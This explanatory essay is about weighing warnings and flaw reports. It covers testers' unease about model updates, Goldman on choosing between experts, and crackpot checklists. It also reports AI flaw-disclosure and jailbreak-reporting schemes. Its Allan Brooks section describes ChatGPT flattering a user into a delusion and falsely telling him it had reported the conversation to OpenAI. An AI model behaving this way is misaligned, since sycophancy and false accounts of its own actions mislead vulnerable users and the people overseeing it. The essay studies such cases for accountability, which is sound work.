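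Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 30% of the good ones. Their unease should raise the chance of a fault from 10% to about 23%. If a flattering model is as likely as a good one to please users, a successful trial shouldn't lower that figure, so the company would still have a good reason to delay the release and find out what the testers had noticed. Testers may recognise a pattern before they can describe it, like a nurse who says that a patient looks wrong, so a vague report isn't necessarily careless.

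The 30% figure is invented, though, and the case for listening to testers depends on it. OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If they report unease about every update, their reports don't help identify the harmful ones. The company has promised to block releases based on such impressions even when the measurements look good. Keeping a record of these impressions would show whether this is worth the delays.

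OpenAI spotted the problem with its GPT-4o update within two days of finishing the release, while Anthropic took weeks to find its bugs. One likely reason is that the update pushed the model's behaviour in one direction, whereas Anthropic's bugs caused several unrelated symptoms for a minority of users.

### The chatbot that seemed to write first

In 2024 a Reddit user called SentuBill posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to start a conversation by asking how the first week of high school had gone. SentuBill asked whether ChatGPT had just messaged first, and it said it had done so to check in.

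Tangermann's *OpenAI Says It's Fixed Issue Where ChatGPT Appeared to Be Messaging Users* describes the argument that followed. Some publications said they had confirmed the exchange by looking at its log on ChatGPT's website. But the developer Benjamin de Kraker showed how to produce a very similar log by telling ChatGPT in advance to open with a question, sending it a message and then deleting that message. The log was therefore evidence, but it couldn't rule out a hoax. Other users then reported similar experiences, including one who said ChatGPT had asked about health symptoms they had mentioned the week before.

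OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. ChatGPT had been trying to answer messages that had failed to send properly and appeared blank, so it either gave a generic reply or used something stored from the user's earlier conversations. This explanation makes a hoax much less likely, though it doesn't prove that SentuBill's screenshot was genuine. Users probably described what was on their screens accurately, but those who thought ChatGPT had decided to contact them were wrong.

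ChatGPT's own answer supported the wrong explanation. When SentuBill asked whether it had written first, ChatGPT replied that it had and gave a considerate reason. It had no memory of deciding anything, and its reply was just a plausible response to a leading question. A user might still mistake that reply for a first-hand account.

### Allan Brooks's complaint to OpenAI

A false answer of this kind misled Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, much more seriously. Over about three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could endanger the internet. He repeatedly asked it whether this was real, and it reassured him. He gave up the belief after he described the discovery to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which told him it was very unlikely to be true.

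Brooks then confronted ChatGPT, which told him that it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI for review. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcript and published an analysis that October. Adler asked OpenAI about this, and the company confirmed that ChatGPT had no way to make such a report. Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's ordinary customer support, which isn't a formal process for reporting flaws in an AI system, and got automated messages before he could reach a person.

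Adler also ran the conversation through automatic tests that OpenAI and MIT researchers had developed to detect unhealthy patterns in chatbot responses. In a sample of 200 messages from ChatGPT, more than 85% showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% told him in some way that he was special. The tests can make mistakes, but Adler applied them to ChatGPT's messages, so the results don't depend on whether Brooks judged his own experience reliably.

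Someone in the support team could easily have confused Brooks's earlier, false belief that he had made a world-changing discovery with his true report that ChatGPT had misled him. The belief was part of the evidence for the report, just as a tenant's confusion is part of the evidence for the carbon monoxide leak they are reporting.

### Users who say a chatbot has awakened

Some users report that a chatbot has become conscious while talking to them. They typically say that after a long conversation it chose a name, described its feelings and asked them to protect it. Few are likely to be lying about what it wrote. As with Blake Lemoine's transcripts of LaMDA, the doubt is about whether the words show that the chatbot is conscious.

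A user who reports that a chatbot has become conscious may be making three separate claims, namely that it is conscious, that it wasn't before, and that it now remembers things or acts when nobody is using it. There is no agreed test for the first claim. The second assumes that a conversation can change the model, but an ordinary chat changes only the text the model is responding to and any notes the company's software saves for later. The third is the easiest to test, because a chatbot that can remember or do something new should be able to demonstrate it.

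An investigator judging a report fairly would start by reading the whole conversation, since a user who has spent three hours asking a chatbot about its hidden self may post only the last page. The investigator would also need to know what instructions the user had given the chatbot and whether it could save information between conversations. A name that reappears the next day looks uncanny to someone who doesn't know that the software saved it.

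The next step is to ask the same questions from a new account, and then again in the voice of someone who thinks conscious machines are absurd. If the chatbot tells the believer that it is awake and the sceptic that it is only a program, it is probably adapting to the person it is talking to. This would show that its statements about its experiences are poor evidence, though it wouldn't prove that it has none. A chatbot's constant denials of consciousness are also poor evidence, since the company may have trained it to make them.

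The investigator can test the chatbot's memory by turning off every feature that stores information, asking the chatbot to choose an unusual word, and then asking for the word in a new conversation. If the chatbot can't give the word, it doesn't have the memory the user thought it had. If it gives the word repeatedly, the company should look for a fault that is passing information between conversations. Such a fault could be a serious breach of privacy, and the company would have missed it by dismissing the user as deluded.

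A thousand similar reports would add little to the case that a chatbot is conscious, because the users may all be talking to the same model. The reports are much better evidence of how the model behaves. If they suddenly become common in the week after an update, the company has reason to check whether the update made the model too eager to agree, even if the company is certain that the model isn't conscious.

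The user's state of mind matters too, mainly because the user may need help. Someone who has stopped sleeping to protect a chatbot is in trouble whether or not the chatbot has feelings. A support worker can't settle whether a chatbot is conscious, but she can explain how the memory feature works, say whether the chatbot can contact the company's engineers, and pass the transcript to somebody who will read it.

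## Ways to test a warning without first deciding whom to trust

After the handyman's report, the hotel manager thought there was about a 20% chance that the balcony of room 214 was unsafe. A surveyor will inspect it for $10,000. If the balcony is unsafe and nobody repairs it, it will fall and cost the hotel $1 million. The manager thinks an inspection has a 50% chance of preventing this, since the surveyor might miss the fault or arrive too late. She should pay for the inspection if

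p × q × L > C

where *p* is the probability that the warning is true, *q* is the chance that investigating a true warning prevents the loss, *L* is the loss and *C* is the cost of investigating. The left side comes to 0.2 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $100,000, which is ten times the surveyor's fee. The inspection stops paying only when *p* falls to C / qL, or 2%.

The manager therefore doesn't have to decide whether the handyman knows what he is talking about. Ana and Ruth, who started with different priors, ended up 73% and 2.4% sure that their balconies were unsafe, but with these figures both should call the surveyor. Small changes in the figures matter only near the threshold. If repairs would cost $200,000, a successful inspection saves only $800,000, so the threshold rises to 2.5% and Ruth can reasonably decline the inspection. She should still lock the balcony door, which costs almost nothing.

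### When there are too many warnings to check

The rule works badly when claims are easy to make and the losses they describe are enormous. Imagine that a stranger writes to the manager about an unexploded bomb under the car park, which he says will do $1 billion of damage. If a search also costs $10,000 and has a 50% chance of preventing the explosion, it is worth paying for whenever the chance that the warning is true is above one in 50,000. If he sends 100 letters, each about a different site, following the rule may mean spending $1 million on searches. Yet the stranger chose the $1 billion figure himself, and naming it took him no effort. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an astronomical reward.

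The probability assigned to a warning should fall as the claimed loss rises, because a person making up a danger can make up a large one as easily as a small one, while large real dangers are rare. But this doesn't tell the manager whether to search. She should search if the chance of a bomb is one in 40,000 but not if it is one in 60,000, and nobody can tell which is right by reading a letter.

It helps more to work from a budget. With $50,000, she can pay for five checks, however many letters pass the test. She should rank the warnings by pqL / C, the loss she can expect to prevent for each dollar, and start at the top. The balcony scores 10, while a bomb letter with a one in a million chance of being true scores 0.05. Because this ranking rewards exaggeration, she should estimate the loss herself instead of copying the reporter's figure. She can also look for a check that covers many claims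 at once, such as one sweep of the grounds with a metal detector, or a cheap one, such as phoning the stranger to ask how he knows.

### Choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a harder case, in which a layperson must choose between two experts who contradict each other. Suppose the manager hires two engineers, and one says the balcony is sound while the other says it will fall. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence she could use.

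| Kind of evidence | What the manager might notice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | One engineer answers every objection and the other doesn't | A practised debater can do this without being right |
| Agreement from other experts | Most engineers side with one of them | They may all be following the same person |
| Other experts' appraisals, including credentials | One has better qualifications | Examiners tend to pass people who share their own views |
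| Interests and biases | One works for the builder | A whole profession can share a bias |
| Track record | One has been right about earlier balconies | The manager often can't find it out in time |

The manager can't judge most of the arguments directly. If one engineer says the bolts have lost too much metal to corrosion, the manager doesn't know how much they have lost or how much is too much. Goldman calls such statements esoteric, as opposed to exoteric statements, which a layperson can check. The manager can still notice that one engineer has a reply to every argument and the other has none, which Goldman thinks is some evidence of superior expertise. He puts much less weight on quick, smooth answers, because people can learn to give those.

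Goldman also points out that a person's agreement can add no evidence even if he sometimes disagrees. If a junior engineer backs his boss 80% of the time whether she is right or wrong, his support adds nothing to what she has already said. If he backs her 80% of the time when she is right and 40% of the time when she is wrong, his support doubles the odds that she is right. A foreman who passes on only the complaints he has checked adds evidence in the same way.

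To show how financial interests can affect conclusions, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. If both groups had studied the same proportion of bad drugs and the non-profit studies were always right, the company studies would have identified at most about one bad drug in seven or eight. But companies may have mainly funded studies of drugs they expected to do well, so the figures don't show how much of the gap came from bias.

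Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Judging an expert's record requires knowing the right answers, which a layperson can sometimes learn because a statement that only experts can assess (an "esoteric" one) can later become one that anyone can check (an "exoteric" one). Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody there on the day can look up and see. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a layperson can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that this person knows something about the subject.

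Goldman admits that laypeople will often lack the evidence they need. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further and argues that trying to settle such cases won't reliably leave us with better-justified judgements. It distinguishes assessing the issue oneself from assessing the experts, and agrees with Goldman that the first is unpromising for someone without training. The manager can also get new evidence. She can ask both engineers what would happen if a crew piled sandbags on the balcony, and then have a crew do it. If one engineer predicts that it will sag by two inches and the other that it won't move, she can measure the balcony to see which prediction was right.

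### Two checklists

In *Warnings* (2017), Clarke and Eddy offer a more elaborate method, the Cassandra coefficient, meant to show which warnings deserve a closer look. It has four components: the warning itself, the decision makers who would have to act, the person making the prediction, and the critics who reject it. A user would ask, for example, whether the danger has ever occurred before and whether the predictor relies on data.

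The questions about decision makers and critics mostly help predict whether people will ignore a warning. An organisation can use them to find where it is likely to miss something. But people ignore false warnings for the same reasons as true ones, so a decision maker's inattention is not evidence that a warning is true.

A bigger problem is survivorship bias, since Clarke and Eddy worked from seven disasters that experts had correctly predicted. Suppose 100 of 10,000 warnings are true, and the coefficient picks out 90 of them. If it also picks out 5% of the false ones, about 15% of its selections will be true. If it picks out half of the false ones, fewer than 2% will be, which is hardly better than choosing at random. The seven cases fit both possibilities equally well. People who didn't know the outcomes would have to score a large set of old warnings, both true and false, to find out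 how many false ones the coefficient picks out.

In 2017, Clarke and Eddy applied their method to warnings that nobody could yet judge, including some about AI and new viruses. This is a fairer test because they couldn't use hindsight. Covid-19 appeared within three years, which counts in their favour, but many people had also warned of a pandemic without using their method.

*The Crackpot Index*, by the mathematical physicist John Baez, is a half-joking list of signs that a revolutionary theory in physics is worthless, with points for each. Everyone starts at minus 5. An amateur whose theory is correct and makes a testable prediction could still score 70. He would get 10 points for beginning his letter by saying that he has worked on the theory for twenty years, 10 more for saying that he worked entirely alone, 20 for putting four words in capitals, 15 for writing "Einstien" three times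 and 20 for complaining that people ridiculed his last theory. A professor who politely presents a testable theory based on one well-known falsehood would score minus 4.

Baez's index adds one point for every statement that is "widely agreed on to be false", so it penalizes a true theory that contradicts a common mistake. Each word in capitals adds five points, and mentioning past ridicule adds 20, whether the ridicule was real or imagined. The heaviest penalty, however, is for the content of the theory. The index adds 50 points for claiming to have a revolutionary theory but making no concrete testable predictions, which a reader can check without forming any opinion of the writer.

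*The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, Caldwell's adaptation of the list for an online group that discusses prime numbers, takes off 5 points for each refereed publication in a closely related area. Under that rule, fourteen papers would cancel the amateur's 70 points even if his letter stayed the same.

Most letters that score 70 are probably worthless, so a busy physicist may be right to read them last. He also loses little by throwing away a correct one, since somebody else may discover the same thing later. But people could die if someone throws away a correct letter about a dam, and its writer may have used capitals only because nobody answered her first three letters.

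The two checklists also disagree. Clarke reports that Cassandras invite other experts to prove them wrong, while Baez's crackpot index adds 10 points for offering prize money to anyone who finds a flaw. Such an invitation is weak evidence either way. A hearer learns much more from whether anyone accepted it and what they found.

### Putting the evidence first

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the bank analyst Meredith Whitney, one of Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras, noticed that Citigroup was paying its investors more than it earned. Anyone with the bank's accounts could check this without knowing who she was. Several procedures can make other warnings easier to check in this way.

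The simplest test is to ask the reporter for steps that someone else can repeat. With an AI system, one attempt may prove little. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice 3% of the time, an engineer who asks it the same question ten times has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need 99 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The reporter should therefore say how often the fault appeared, and the engineer should say how many times she tried before she writes "could not reproduce". Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) consulted 49 experts on reporting AI flaws and found that the people who receive reports wanted this sort of detail. Their finding doesn't show that detailed reports lead to faster repairs.

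Preserved logs are useful if the reporter couldn't have altered them. One developer deleted a message to make it look as if ChatGPT had written first, so even a log on the company's own website can mislead. It is safer for the reporter to give the company a session ID so that staff can check their own records. This worked for Claude Code users in April 2026, though only because the head of the product was willing to look. A reporter who doesn't expect the company to cooperate should immediately give a copy of the log to someone neutral.

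For forecasts, the equivalent of a log is a dated statement of the probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score to grade these statements. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The village watchman gave 50 flood warnings, and five came true. He would have scored 0.09 if he had said "10%" each time, and 0.73 if he had said "90%". Someone who always says "50%" scores 0.25.

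The experiment in which advisers guessed people's weights gives some support to keeping a record of how accurate each person's predictions are, at least where the right answer is known quickly. For someone forecasting a catastrophe, that record has to come from their predictions about smaller, earlier events.

Another procedure is to hide the reporter's identity from the reviewer. The experiment in which Kate received more backlash than Kevin for identical words suggests that a name can change how people respond. It doesn't show that hiding the name leads to better decisions about warnings, and direct evidence for that seems scarce. Hiding the name also removes useful information, such as whether the reporter has had the right training. A reviewer can avoid much of this loss by reading the evidence and writing down her judgement before learning who sent it. If she then changes her mind, she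 has to explain why. This may not work in a small team, where everybody knows who looks after the valve and can guess who sent the warning.

The reviewer should also have nothing to lose from the answer. At the chemical plant, the engineer who inspected the stuck valve had approved it himself a year earlier. The cancer drug figures suggest that interests can affect even published research, though they don't measure what happens when an outsider takes over a review. But outsiders may know less about the valve, and somebody has to pay them. A surveyor who hopes for more work from the hotel may hesitate to condemn its balconies.

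### Reporting flaws in AI systems

Software companies have dealt with outsiders' reports of security holes for decades, and Longpre and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure by outsiders made companies release repairs much faster. In 2025, a group of 34 researchers proposed a similar system for general-purpose AI. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, describe a standard report that would contain

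- the system and the time of the problem
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies it violates
- tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first
- for bad answers, a measure of how often they appear in response to relevant prompts.

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model would report it to a new Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass the report to everyone the flaw affects. That might include the developer, companies that build products on the model, websites that host it and government agencies. The public would hear about the flaw later, so that companies had time to fix it before anyone could exploit it. The researchers want a shared center because a flaw in one model often exists in others. They also want companies to accept anonymous reports and promise not to sue people who investigate in good faith. Longpre said in Stanford HAI's *A Framework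 to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) that people currently either email a developer and never hear of the flaw again, or shame the company on social media, and that neither ensures a fix.

Longpre and colleagues have since built a reporting website called FLARE-AI. They first compared 12 existing systems. One asked for only seven pieces of information and another for 53, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while people who receive the reports wanted enough detail to act on. As a compromise, FLARE-AI requires six answers and allows up to 30.

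The reporting form begins with three yes-or-no questions about the flaw, not the reporter. The first two ask whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intentions could use it. The answers sort reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards, and determine which questions appear next. The third asks whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the website refuses the report and refers the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

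This sorting doesn't establish whether a report is true, so somebody at each organisation still has to test it. The format has a section for "steps to reproduce", so it suits warnings about repeatable faults much better than, for example, an employee's warning that her company is racing towards catastrophe.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a website for reporting AI flaws. When it opened in July 2026, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advised on the design, but that doesn't mean they adopted the website. The designers had tested early versions with security researchers and fixed confusing questions, but had not yet measured whether the website leads to more reports or faster repairs.

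Developers vary in how they let outsiders report jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) looked at these arrangements in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Both work for organisations that do AI safety research and are campaigning for better channels, so they have an interest in finding the present ones inadequate. They describe what developers offered in August 2026 as follows.

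| Developer | How an outsider could report a jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | A reward programme for weapons-related jailbreaks, for people it accepts and who sign a confidentiality agreement; a programme open to anyone for cyberattack-related jailbreaks of one model, Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | A reward programme for weapons-related jailbreaks, for people it accepts and who sign a confidentiality agreement |
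| Google | Feedback buttons inside the product; its security programme excludes jailbreaks |
| Meta | Its security programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | An email address; its reward programme excludes jailbreaks |

Anthropic's open programme comes closest to the 2025 proposal. Participants don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, may tell other affected companies, and may publish their findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. But the programme covers only one kind of flaw in one model, and none of the five companies appears to have adopted the standard report for all its products.

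Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to grade a successful attack as minor, and outsiders who can't see the criteria can't easily show that it has done so. People who report jailbreaks may not get a grade at all. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that he says produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. He had included screenshots of the model's answers, and the company could have checked his report by asking him for the prompts and trying them.
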